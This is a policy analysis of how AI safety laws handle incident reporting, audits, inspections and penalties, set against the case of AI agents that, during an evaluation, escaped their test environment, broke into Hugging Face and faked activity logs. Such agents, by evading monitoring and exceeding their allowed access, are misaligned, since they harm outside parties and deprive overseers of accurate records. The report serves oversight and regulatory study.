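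It is much harder to say whether the incident falls under the fourth category. Faking an activity log looks like a deceptive technique, and it would undermine the developer's monitoring. The law makes an exception for evaluations designed to elicit the deceptive behaviour itself. That is narrower than KQED's report that the law "expressly excludes" the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running, because OpenAI had designed its test to measure hacking. Nobody had asked the models to leave the test environment or to hide what they were doing. OpenAI could argue that any test of hacking skill, run with the filters off, encourages a model to get around security controls.

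The deception must also have demonstrated materially increased catastrophic risk. Agents that can break into one company without a human noticing might do the same to a hospital or an electricity supplier, which supports reporting. But these agents were looking for test answers, and their victim stopped them fairly quickly. SB 53 doesn't define "materially increased", and no court appears to have interpreted the phrase.

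The state concluded that OpenAI had no duty to report. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told an Assembly hearing on 10 August that the attack "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local. Snow may not have known about the faked logs, the best evidence for the fourth category, because METR published its findings later that month. The office doesn't seem to have changed its view. It told Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable".

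Snow's view doesn't bind a court, but California relied on its general law against unfair business practices when it sued OpenAI over the attack in November (Lecher, 2026, *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack*).

The public learned about the attack because Hugging Face and OpenAI chose to disclose it. Mission Local lists other incidents that SB 53 didn't cover, including cases at Anthropic and Meta. In another incident on the list, OpenAI agents hijacked a German website in May 2026, but the public didn't learn of it until Reuters reported it in September.

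Even if the attack had been reportable, California might have struggled to prove that a report was late, because its 15-day deadline runs from when the developer discovers the incident. OpenAI acknowledged that it had detected irregular activity in May, but METR and its fellow investigators agreed to examine only the period from 26 June to 13 July and not to assess how well the company had investigated and responded. An enforcer would need records of the earlier period and of the company's investigation and response to establish when OpenAI knew enough to report.

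### Would the EU definition have covered it?

The attack didn't kill anyone or seriously disrupt critical infrastructure, and serious harm to property would be difficult to show. The strongest argument for reporting it concerns fundamental rights, which in the EU include the protection of personal data. If the agents obtained personal data about Hugging Face's European users, the attack might qualify as a serious incident. When KQED published its account, it was unclear whether the agents had taken any customer data.

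The Code of Practice, which OpenAI has signed, gives a clearer basis for requiring a report. Its five-day deadline for serious cybersecurity breaches expressly includes cyberattacks. But the Code can't widen the Act's definition, so OpenAI could argue that no deadline applies unless the breach led to one of the four results listed in the Act. It could also argue that one of the models was exempt because it was unreleased, since the Act generally excludes models that a company is still using for research and development before putting them on the market. That argument wouldn't cover the whole incident, because OpenAI also named GPT-5.6 Sol, which it did not describe as a pre-release model.

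Companies' reports to the AI Office are not public, so outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI filed one. If the five-day deadline applied, it probably expired in late July, just before the Commission gained the power to fine model providers.

The Commission itself later asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information, according to an article in the news outlet Rapporteur summarized in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). It asked how many incidents had occurred, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices in response. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming technically harder to monitor.

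The first question suggests that the Commission had not received a full count of incidents through the reporting duty, perhaps because the companies didn't consider all of them reportable. The Commission could still ask about them, but California's Office of Emergency Services has no comparable power under SB 53. If a company decides that an event falls below the threshold, the office may never learn enough to disagree.

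### California's reporting channel

The office, often called Cal OES, receives reports through an online portal. According to its *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page, developers and members of the public can report critical safety incidents confidentially. Large developers can use the same portal to submit their summaries of catastrophic risk from internal use.

SB 53 requires the reporting form to ask for the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies as reportable, a short description, and whether it involved internal use of a model. The form need not ask what caused the incident or what the developer has done to prevent another one, both of which the EU's Code of Practice covers. Asking why the incident qualifies may also discourage reports from people outside the company, because someone who has seen an AI agent attack their website will rarely know whether the model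 used deceptive techniques against its developer.

Cal OES doesn't appear to have published a count or summary of the reports it has received. Its first yearly summary is due on 1 January 2027, according to *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, an entry in the state's register of official reports. In August 2026, the entry showed that nothing had been filed. The summary must combine and anonymize the information, and because there are so few frontier developers, the office may have to omit much of it to avoid identifying them. The summary will also cover only incidents the office has reviewed, and Cal OES doesn't have to read reports from the public.

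A low number of reports would be hard to interpret. At the August hearing, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53", according to Mission Local. She also said that no frontier company had met the law's reporting thresholds when it passed. If she was right, companies might file no reports even if they all complied.

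The office has at least started to gain relevant expertise. One of the writers of the Carnegie report by Singer, Ziosi and colleagues now works there. That report lists how to triage incident information among the important early decisions in carrying out SB 53.

### Proposals to widen the duty

OpenAI called for changes to SB 53 in August 2026. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* quotes OpenAI's proposal that developers monitor models during training and evaluation for conduct that could bypass another company's security controls and compromise its confidential information. Such conduct closely matches the Hugging Face attack. Developers need this monitoring to discover incidents, but the state won't learn of them unless developers must also report what they find.

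On 18 November, the California governor's office announced recommendations to expand incident reporting, have the state set baseline safety standards, and require independent testing throughout a model's development (*Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). Under the recommendations, the state could also order a company to shut down a model in an emergency. The Government Operations Agency prepared them after consulting four outside experts and Cal OES.

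The announcement cites dozens of recent incidents in which models escaped test environments and exploited weaknesses on outside platforms, but it doesn't specify which incidents companies would have to report. Legislators could keep the present categories but remove the requirement that someone be hurt. A theft of model weights would then be reportable immediately, and the Hugging Face attack would be reportable as a loss of control. Legislators could instead add a category for unauthorized access to other people's computer systems, which would cover the attack without anyone having to decide what counts as loss of control. Either change would need legislation.

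### Crash reports for automated vehicles

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle-safety regulator, initially set a low threshold for reporting crashes. In June 2021 it ordered manufacturers and operators to report crashes involving automated driving systems, which drive without constant human supervision, and certain driver-assistance systems, such as Tesla's Autopilot. The order applied if the system was in use within 30 seconds of the crash. NHTSA used its existing power to demand information, so it did not need a new statute or years of rulemaking.

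Companies originally had one day to report a serious crash and ten days to update the report. Operators of automated vehicles reported minor crashes once a month. In a little over ten months, companies reported 130 crashes of automated vehicles and 392 crashes of vehicles with driver assistance. No one was hurt in 108 of the 130, so a rule that covered only crashes with injuries would have missed more than four-fifths of them. Minor crashes can reveal a fault, such as a tendency to brake suddenly, before it kills anyone.

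NHTSA publishes much of this information, but the figures are a poor basis for comparing companies. A manufacturer whose cars automatically send back crash data will learn of more crashes than one that waits for customers to complain, and the order doesn't require companies to report how far their vehicles have driven.

A company can also report on time but leave out the most important fact. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, throwing her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The Cruise car hit her and stopped, then dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over. Cruise reported the crash to NHTSA but did not mention that its car had dragged her.

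In September 2024 Cruise agreed to pay NHTSA a civil penalty of $1.5 million and accept closer supervision. Two months later it admitted to federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report to influence an investigation, and agreed to pay a criminal fine of $500,000. Investigators had a victim and the car's video to compare with Cruise's account. If an AI developer's report omitted that its agents had faked their logs, the developer might hold the only evidence of the omission.

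In June 2025 NHTSA relaxed its order, giving companies five days to report serious crashes and no longer requiring reports of some minor ones. An agency can adjust its rules this way after it has seen the reports. A regulator that starts with a very high reporting threshold has less to learn from because it doesn't see the incidents it excluded.

### Confidential reports in aviation

On 1 December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Washington hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood an ambiguous instruction about their approach. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's.

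The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a reporting scheme the following year, but pilots were reluctant to admit mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences. In 1976 NASA, which has no power to punish pilots, took over and began running the Aviation Safety Reporting System.

Pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and cabin crew can send NASA an account of anything they consider unsafe. Analysts read the reports, sometimes call the sender for details, and warn the FAA or others about urgent hazards. They remove identifying details before adding reports to a public database. NASA passes on information about accidents and crimes, which the scheme's confidentiality doesn't cover.

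The FAA has agreed not to use the other reports for enforcement. If it learns of a violation some other way, it will generally waive the penalty for someone who reported it within ten days, as long as the violation was inadvertent and the person meets other conditions. This gives people a strong personal reason to report, and NASA has received more than two million reports. Because reporting is voluntary, the number doesn't measure how common mistakes are.

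Several features would be hard to copy for AI. With only about ten frontier developers, a description of the model may reveal which company filed the report, whereas two pilots among tens of thousands can remain anonymous. Pilots mostly fear losing their licences, but companies also fear lawsuits, bad publicity and giving information to competitors. The scheme might work better for individual researchers than for companies, particularly for near misses that no law requires anyone to report. It could operate alongside mandatory reporting, as it does in aviation, where airlines must still notify the National Transportation Safety Board, the federal accident investigator, of serious accidents.

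### How low should the threshold be?

A low reporting threshold can produce more reports than regulators can read. About 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. If developers had to report every attempt by an agent to get around a restriction, one test could generate hundreds of reports, most of them about harmless failures. Companies worried about penalties might report everything, and an office with few technical staff could then miss a serious incident.

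A high reporting threshold saves the regulator time but leaves it uninformed about incidents that fall below it. Under SB 53, for example, the state had no legal right to a report on one of the most widely discussed AI incidents of 2026. The regulator also loses the chance to notice when several companies have the same problem, which matters because each company sees only its own incidents.

California's threshold is probably too high. If developers instead had to report any event in which a model gained unauthorized access to someone else's system, most harmless test failures would still be excluded. The governor's office says there have been dozens of recent incidents of roughly this kind. Even if developers reported 100 a year, Cal OES would receive about two a week, half of what the Chemical Safety Board expected under its accident-reporting rule. The number may grow as companies run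 more agents, so a fixed rule might need revision within a few years.

Legislators can also set different deadlines for different incidents. NHTSA originally required companies to report serious crashes within a day but let them report minor ones monthly. Large AI developers could add a list of lesser incidents to the summaries of internal risk they already send California. But the list would help only if Cal OES had staff who could spot patterns in it and the power to ask developers what had happened.

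### What whistleblowers can add

Employees can reveal an incident that their company has failed to recognize or decided not to report. SB 53 protects certain employees who report to the attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible person inside the company. The protection applies if they have reasonable cause to believe that the company has violated the act, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety because of a catastrophic risk.

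An employee can raise the second concern even if no critical safety incident has occurred. An OpenAI safety researcher who believed before the July attack that the test environment could not contain the agents might therefore have been legally protected in warning the attorney general. Under the state's interpretation, the company had no duty to report the escape even after it happened.

Large developers must provide an anonymous internal channel for employees' disclosures, update the employee monthly on any investigation, and share disclosures with officers and directors at least once a quarter. They don't have to share a disclosure with an executive whom the employee has accused. An employee who sues for retaliation must first show that the disclosure contributed to the company's action. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have taken the same action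 without the disclosure.

These protections cover only employees who are "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". A server engineer who comes across faked logs may not qualify. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, criticizes late amendments that narrowed eligibility, and the legislature's analysis confirms that one amendment removed contractors. Excluding them leaves a significant gap, because outside specialists do some of the testing that might expose a dangerous model. California's general whistleblower law still protects other employees who report a violation of law, but it helps less when conduct is dangerous and the employee can't identify a rule the company has broken.

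The act also directs protected employees to the attorney general rather than Cal OES. An employee who reports through Cal OES's public portal may therefore have to rely on the general law too. From January 2027, the attorney general must publish a yearly anonymized summary of employees' reports, separate from Cal OES's summary of incidents. If both summaries contain enough detail, comparing them could show whether employees are raising concerns that companies are not reporting.

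The EU's AI Office opened an encrypted channel for whistleblowers in November 2025. Since August 2026, the EU's whistleblower directive has protected people who report breaches of the AI Act, including contractors and former employees. But many people who build and test the leading American models work in the United States, where European employment protections are unlikely to help them if they lose their jobs.

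## Checking compliance: information requests, inspections and outside audits

After an incident report, a complaint or a worried employee tells a regulator where to look, the regulator has to check whether the company's account of its models is true. It usually starts with the company's own documents, such as a safety framework or a summary of training data. In an open letter that Uuk summarized in November 2026, three campaign groups told EU leaders that the AI Act's most demanding duties rest on providers' own declarations. They asked the EU to build the capacity to check such claims, including how much computing power a company used and what its evaluations found.

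### What the AI Office can demand

The AI Office normally talks to a company before using its formal powers. The European Commission calls these "technical compliance dialogues" its "first tool of choice" and says the Office may go further if they are not enough. The talks require few resources and let companies ask what the Office expects. But they are private, so outsiders can't tell whether a company changed anything as a result.

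The European Commission's first formal power is to request information. According to its *Article 91* page, which reproduces the law, it can ask a provider for the documents the Act requires the provider to keep, and for anything else the Commission needs to assess compliance. The request must state its legal basis, its purpose, a deadline and the fines for misleading answers. The provider must supply the information. Its lawyers may answer for it, but the company remains responsible for any errors.

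The Office can also test the model itself. The European Commission's *Article 92* page gives two grounds for an evaluation. The first is that a company's answers were insufficient to judge whether it complies, so for an ordinary compliance question the Office has to ask for information before it can test. The second is to investigate a large-scale risk from one of the most advanced models, for instance after an alert from the Act's panel of independent scientists.

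Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), examiners can demand a model's weights, its source code, access to the servers it runs on, and the ability to alter the model's state during a test. The Commission can also make the developer switch off any logging that would record what the examiners did. This is a sensible precaution, because a developer that knew the test questions could train its next model to pass them. The regulation entered into force on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*, eight days after the Commission gained its enforcement powers.

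The Commission can appoint outside experts to run an evaluation. It must consider whether they have had a contract with any provider, not only the one under examination, in at least the previous twelve months. Few organisations can test frontier models, and developers are their natural customers, so applying this criterion strictly could exclude most qualified candidates. However, the regulation doesn't automatically disqualify experts who have had such a contract. The company under examination can comment on the choice of expert, but the Commission makes the decision.

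If the Office finds a problem, the European Commission can ask a provider to meet its documentation and copyright duties, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, according to the Commission's *Article 93* page. It can also request measures to reduce a large-scale risk, but only if an evaluation has given rise to "serious and substantiated concern". The Office therefore needs enough technical staff to run an evaluation before the Commission can use this second power. A company can settle the matter by offering commitments, which the Commission can make binding.

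These steps could take many months. But the implementing regulation lets the Commission keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings if the provider appears to have broken the Act and there is an urgent risk of serious damage. A fine takes longer because the Commission must first send the company its preliminary findings and give it at least 21 days to reply.

None of these three articles lets officials enter a model developer's premises. According to Mondaq, the Omnibus gave the AI Office the power to enter premises and interview people, but only for the AI systems it supervises. An inspector examining a chatbot at a company's offices would probably learn something about the model behind it, but the company could still object to questions that were only about the model.

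### The requests of August 2026

*EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026), by the consultancy Nemko Digital, describes one set of the AI Office's first formal requests, sent to some developers of the most advanced models about safety and security. The Office asked how the companies protected their models against theft by people or other AI systems, and how they secured their physical infrastructure. It also asked what access they gave outside evaluators, whether they acted on the evaluators' recommendations, and how they monitored their models after release.

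The Commission did not name the recipients. Commission vice-president Henna Virkkunen said some developers did not receive these questions because the Commission had already held close talks with them. In the other set, the Office told the more than 30 companies without adequate training summaries to supply them and to explain how they complied with EU copyright law.

Published accounts disagree about when the requests went out. Mondaq gives 29 August, which must be wrong because Borak (2026) reported the requests on 26 August in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*. Mätzler gives Monday 24 August in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. As a lawyer whose firm represents model providers in the EU, he probably saw the letters. His date also fits Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler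 leurs pratiques de sécurité*, in which Virkkunen said the Commission had first used its powers that week. Mondaq's date may come from a LinkedIn post that Virkkunen published on the weekend of 29 August, which is quoted in Boursorama's *après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations à des dizaines d'entreprises*.

It is also not immediately clear whether companies had to answer. Mätzler reports that the letters were titled "Simple request for information". Under EU competition law, a company may ignore a "simple" request and risks a fine only if it replies with false or misleading information. The Omnibus added the same rule to the AI Act. Agence Europe's *Second compromise on revision of AI Act* describes the rule as it appeared in a draft by the member states, and Mondaq explains that it covers only the AI systems under the Office's exclusive supervision.

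Article 91 makes no such distinction for models. The European Commission's *Article 101* page lists failure to comply with an Article 91 request among the grounds for a fine. The August letters went to model providers about their duties as model providers, so they were binding whatever their title. The title could still matter if the Commission tried to fine a company for not replying, because the Commission would have to show intent or negligence, and the company could say the word "simple" had misled it.

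By December the requests had produced no public findings. Virkkunen told journalists in Lisbon that the companies had replied to the safety questions and that the Office was analysing their replies, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). The Commission doesn't appear to have said how many of the other 30 or so companies have since published a training summary, which would be the simplest measure of whether the requests worked.

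The Office also followed up with OpenAI and Anthropic about the summer's hacking incidents. Officials said in The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* that both companies had briefed the Commission before the incidents became public. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), citing Euronews, says the Office then sent formal requests because it found the documents the companies had volunteered insufficient. Virkkunen's description of those requests matches the August safety questions, so the two are probably the same.

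Virkkunen told ECO that more specific questions followed on Friday 6 November. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* dates them to October, but it relies on unnamed sources. Virkkunen said that both companies had reported incidents as the Act requires, but that the Commission still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that companies sometimes don't know what their own agents are doing. If she is right, even an honest answer to an information request may be incomplete, and the Office would need to examine activity logs or test the models to learn more.

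Bloomberg's sources said the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies in December or January. A spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had sent requests and was assessing the replies. The companies could dispute whether the Act covers models still in testing. According to a Commission official cited in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, the Commission won't apply the rules during testing, but they do apply if a model escapes and affects the EU market. No court has ruled on that interpretation.

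### New York City's audits of hiring software

New York City has required audits of some AI tools for longer than any other jurisdiction. Under Local Law 144, an employer may not use an automated tool to screen job applicants or candidates for promotion unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year.

The audit mainly involves calculating the rate at which the tool selects people of each sex and each racial or ethnic group, then dividing each rate by the highest group's rate. If a tool advances 50% of men and 30% of women, the "impact ratio" for women is 0.6. US agencies that enforce employment law have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign of discrimination. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.6 and keep using the tool without breaking that law, though it might face a discrimination claim under another law.

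The city's rules also narrowed the definition of a tool. The law applies only if the employer relies on the software's output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or lets it override a person's conclusion. An employer that treats a score as one factor among several can decide that the law doesn't apply, and doesn't have to tell anyone.

For *Null Compliance*, Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024) had 155 students search 391 employers' websites for the required documents, much as a job applicant might. The students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices telling candidates about the tools. Fewer than one employer in twenty had posted an audit that the students could find.

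The other employers did not necessarily break the law. Some may not use such software, and others may have concluded that the definition excluded theirs. The researchers used the term "null compliance" because outsiders can't tell these cases from a violation. The published audits may also understate how biased hiring tools are, because an employer with a poor result has a reason to stop using the tool or decide that the law never covered it.

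The Office of the New York State Comptroller examined New York City's checks in *Enforcement of Local Law 144* (2025). The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, mostly waited for complaints and received only two in about two years. When the state's auditors called the city's 311 helpline to ask about hiring tools, operators failed to route three-quarters of the calls correctly, so some people who wanted to complain may never have reached the department.

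The department had also reviewed the websites of 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The state's auditors checked the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations. The auditors called these "potential" because they faced the same difficulty as the students. A missing audit isn't a breach if the employer has no tool that the law covers. Even so, the gap suggests that the department could have found many more leads without new powers, and then asked the employers whether they used such tools.

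For *Auditing Work*, Groves, Metcalf and colleagues (2024) interviewed 16 people involved in the city's audits. The interviewees said auditors had trouble getting data, and they disagreed about what an independent auditor was supposed to do. The law places the duty on the employer, but the software vendor often has the data and may have no obligation to hand it over. AI safety audits should suffer less from this problem, because a frontier developer both has the duty and holds the records.

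### What inspectors accomplish

The effect of inspections is hard to measure because regulators tend to visit workplaces after an accident or an unusually bad year. Injuries would often fall the following year anyway, so comparing the figures before and after a visit exaggerates its effect.

California's workplace-safety agency made it possible to avoid this problem by choosing some workplaces in hazardous industries for inspection at random. Levine, Toffel and Johnson matched 409 of the inspected workplaces with similar ones that had been eligible but not chosen. Besides the 9.4% fall in injuries, they found that the cost of injuries fell by 26% relative to the uninspected workplaces. They estimated that an average inspection saved about $355,000 in medical costs and lost wages over five years. They found no evidence that inspected companies lost jobs or sales, or were more likely to close.

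A later study suggests that choosing the right workplaces matters nearly as much as inspecting them. *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2023) studied a programme in which OSHA assigned some inspections at random. Each inspection prevented about 2.4 serious injuries over five years, a 9% reduction. OSHA could have prevented roughly twice as many by using past data to choose workplaces. In the 2018 inspection experiment in Gujarat, the regulator's own choices also outperformed random ones.

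An inspector could check some AI safeguards on site in a day or two: who can copy a model's weights, whether the company keeps the logs its framework promises, and whether a supposedly isolated test environment can reach the internet. Checking the test environment would have been worthwhile at OpenAI before July 2026. But no regulator has yet published the results of an inspection at a frontier developer, so the size of any effect inspections have on AI safety is unknown.

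### New audit laws in California and Illinois

A legislature that doesn't expect its regulator to hire enough experts can make companies use outside auditors. California Governor Newsom signed two such bills in 2026. *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*, a report by CBS News, says SB 813 sets up a framework for audits that can assess whether AI systems and models comply with state law. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote the other bill, AB 1405, said the state could not expect the industry "to simply grade its own homework". Her bill creates a state registry of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence, transparency and integrity.

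The article describes a framework and a registry but doesn't identify any company that must commission an audit, although the headline mentions requiring them. A registry is still useful, because auditors have more reason to work carefully if the state can remove those who approve whatever a client gives them.

Illinois goes further and will require large frontier developers to undergo a yearly audit from 2028. The auditor will need to see a developer's test results, release decisions and security logs to check whether it followed its own framework. Because the audit is annual, it will often come after the developer has released a model. For example, an audit in March might find that a developer skipped a promised test the previous June, and millions of people could have used the model in the meantime.

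### When the audited company pays

An auditor that a company chooses and pays has a reason to please it, because a strict auditor may lose the contract to a lenient one. Financial audits have the same problem. After the energy company Enron collapsed in 2001, Congress created a public board to inspect accounting firms and barred the firms from selling many consulting services to companies they audit.

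The pressure could be greater in AI. An accounting firm with hundreds of clients can afford to lose one, but an auditor that specialised in frontier developers might depend on two or three for most of its income. It might also want contracts to evaluate their models before release, and so be reluctant to criticise the developers afterwards.

The best evidence on whether changing how auditors are paid helps comes from Gujarat, where a court order has required many polluting factories to commission environmental audits since 1996. The factories picked and paid the auditors. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment with the state's regulator at 473 plants.

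About half of the plants kept the existing system. For the others, the regulator assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. Other technicians repeated the measurements at a sample of the plants soon afterwards. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulate pollution, but the researchers' own measurements showed that 59% did. Many of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit. Auditors under the new rules were 80% less likely to falsely report a reading as within the limit. Auditors who worked under both systems reported more honestly at the plants where the new rules applied, which suggests that the incentives were more at fault than the people. Plants under the new rules then reduced their pollution, and the worst polluters reduced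 it the most.

The experiment changed several things at once, so it doesn't show that central payment alone made the difference. The repeat measurements may have mattered as much, because auditors who expect their measurements to be checked have to worry about getting caught. Pollution is also easier to remeasure than a model's behaviour. Two competent teams could test how well the same model can help with cyberattacks and get different results, depending on how hard they tried to draw out its abilities, and nobody could be sure the lower result was dishonest.

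A state could still adopt most of the Gujarat system for AI. California now has a registry from which it could assign auditors. Illinois and New York already charge developers for the cost of supervision and could add auditors' fees to those charges. Developers would object to giving an auditor they didn't choose access to their trade secrets. The EU has accepted that objection only in part. Experts who evaluate a model for the Commission must keep what they learn confidential, but the developer doesn't choose them.

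### Boeing and delegated certification

Regulators can also authorise a company's own employees to check its work. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which must certify the design of every airliner, has long done this. Since 2009 Boeing has had a unit whose members are paid by the company but approve designs on the FAA's behalf.

The FAA delegates this work mainly because of cost. After the second crash of a Boeing 737 MAX, the agency's acting head, Daniel Elwell, told senators that doing all of it in-house would take about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion. Delegation also means that people who know the aircraft do the checks.

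Two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, in Indonesia in October 2018 and Ethiopia in March 2019, killed 346 people. In both, flight-control software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the aircraft's nose down because of a faulty reading from a single sensor. *Timeline of Activities Leading to the Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX 8 Aircraft* (2020), a report by the Transportation Department's inspector general, traces how the FAA handled the design. The agency at first delegated 28 of 87 certification plans to Boeing, and by November 2016 it had delegated 79 of 91.

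A House of Representatives committee reported on the relationship in *The Design, Development and Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). It found that Boeing had withheld crucial information about MCAS, and that some employees who represented the FAA knew of problems but didn't pass them on. In a 2016 internal survey, 39% of respondents said they had perceived undue pressure.

In December 2020, Congress required the FAA to approve the individual company employees who act for it and forbade companies to interfere with their work. Congress kept delegation, and there was a reasonable case for doing so, since American airlines had very few fatal accidents in the decade when the FAA relied on it heavily. Delegation seems to have failed on the 737 MAX because the FAA no longer understood the design well enough to know which part to examine itself. An AI regulator that relied on company staff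 or hired auditors would run the same risk if it had no experts of its own to read their work critically.

### Checks before launch in China

Boeing could not deliver the 737 MAX to airlines until the FAA had certified it. The EU and the American states do not require similar government approval before a frontier model is released, but China does for many chatbots.

The Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, issued its *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* with six other government bodies in 2023. A company offering the public a service that could influence opinion or mobilise people must carry out a security assessment and file details of its algorithm with the authorities. In practice, officials treat what the text calls a filing as a licence. They review the documents and test the service, and the company waits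 for their answer before launching it publicly.

A technical document from February 2024 sets out how companies should test their models. Companies need a bank of at least 2,000 test questions. When reviewers check a sample of 1,000 answers by hand, at least 90% must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a set of questions it should not answer. Much of the testing concerns political content, beginning with violations of "core socialist values", so passing is little evidence of whether a model could help someone build a weapon.

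Baidu, a Chinese search company, unveiled its chatbot Ernie Bot in March 2023 but did not open it to the general public until 31 August, after the regulator cleared it. By the end of 2024 the regulator had accepted 302 services. But the Financial Times reported in June 2025 that an application by Apple and Alibaba to offer AI features on iPhones in China had stalled at the regulator amid the trade dispute with the United States.

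Under this system, an idle or understaffed regulator therefore keeps companies from launching. Companies have a strong reason to submit complete documents and to want the regulator to have enough staff, as American drug companies did when they accepted user fees. The regulator doesn't have to find out who has failed to file, at least among companies large enough that people notice their launches. But harmless services wait along with dangerous ones, and officials can delay an application for reasons unrelated to safety without defending a decision in court.

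A check before launch also covers only what the company submits. Developers update their models often, so the regulator needs later inspections or new filings to learn whether the service still behaves as it did in the tests. The Chinese measures exempt models that a company develops or uses without offering to the public. If a Chinese developer's agents escaped during an internal test, as OpenAI's did, the filing requirement would not have let the regulator examine them beforehand.

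## Penalties and deterrence

A company caught breaking a safety law may keep breaking it if the breach earns more than the penalty costs. *Crime and Punishment* (Becker, 1968) gave economists their standard way of analysing this choice. Becker argued that offenders have the same basic motives as everyone else but face different costs and benefits.

### Becker's model

According to Becker, a person commits an offence if it offers more expected utility (benefit weighted by probability) than other uses of the same time and resources. For a company that cares only about money, this gives a simple rule. It complies when

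p × F > G

Here p is the probability of punishment, F is the size of the penalty, and G is what the company gains by breaking the law. The expected penalty is p × F. If a breach would earn a company $10 million and the fine is $50 million, the company complies only if it thinks the chance of having to pay is more than one in five.

A breach leads to a penalty only if a regulator detects it, decides to pursue it and wins the case. If the chance of getting through each step is 80%, the probability of a penalty, p, is only about 51%.

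The simple rule assumes that the company is indifferent to risk. Becker's full version is EU = pU(Y − f) + (1 − p)U(Y), where EU is the expected utility of the offence, Y is the income from it, f is the punishment converted into money, and U measures how much the offender values a given sum. A 10% increase in the fine deters a cautious offender more than a 10% increase in the chance of punishment, because a cautious offender fears a rare but ruinous fine. The reverse is true for an offender who likes risk. Becker cited studies of seven serious crimes in which offenders usually responded more to the chance of punishment than to its severity, and inferred that they liked risk. A start-up gambling on becoming the dominant AI company might behave similarly.

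Governments have to pay for police and courts to raise the chance that offenders are caught and punished, whereas a fine mostly moves money from the offender to the state. If offenders are indifferent to risk, the cheapest policy in Becker's model is therefore to catch very few of them and fine those few enormous amounts. In practice, judges and voters resist ruinous penalties for modest breaches, and a company can't pay more than it owns. AI laws also cap fines. When the cap is too low, a regulator can strengthen deterrence only by catching and punishing more breaches, which takes staff.

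### What a week's delay is worth

Suppose a developer has promised to run a safety test that would delay a new model by a week, but skips it and releases the model on time. If the delay would have cost a full week's turnover, the developer gains 1/52 of its annual turnover, or about 1.9%. The EU's maximum fine for a large provider of general-purpose models is 3% of annual turnover. Even if the European Commission set every fine at the maximum, complying would make financial sense only if the developer thought its chance of being fined was above 1.9/3, or about 64%.

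This overstates the gain, because extra sales also bring extra costs. A developer that keeps 20 cents of each extra dollar of sales as profit gains about 0.4% of its annual turnover from the extra week, and a 13% chance of the maximum fine would be enough to deter it. The table shows the results for a company with $10 billion in annual turnover. The last column assumes the company is certain to pay California's maximum of $1 million for every violation.

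| Profit on each extra dollar of sales | Gain from skipping the test | Chance of the maximum EU fine needed to deter | Violations California would have to count |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1.00 (the full week's turnover) | $192 million | 64% | 193 |
| $0.50 | $96 million | 32% | 97 |
| $0.20 | $38 million | 13% | 39 |

California's cap of $1 million per violation is far too low to deter this company from a single violation. At a 20% margin, the company makes $1 million in profit in less than four and a half hours. Even a developer with just over $500 million in revenue, the smallest that can face the penalty, would make that much in under four days at the same margin. SB 53 doesn't specify how to count violations. If a court treated each day after the skipped test as a separate violation, the company could face about $30 million in penalties after a month, still less than the $38 million gain.

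The same cap could work well for a duty that costs little to meet. If a developer could save $100,000 by not preparing a transparency report, a 10% chance of a $1 million penalty would cancel the saving. SB 53's penalties are therefore better suited to making companies publish documents than to making them delay a profitable release. A company has more reason to withhold a document, though, if it would reveal something embarrassing.

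The week's gain could also be smaller or larger than the table shows. A delay may only postpone sales, but a company that releases its model after a competitor may lose customers for years. The EU's cap on fines is based on worldwide turnover from all of a company's products. If AI models brought in only 5% of a conglomerate's turnover, a 4% chance of the maximum fine would outweigh a week of those sales. A company that sells little except AI has much more to gain from an early release relative to its maximum fine.

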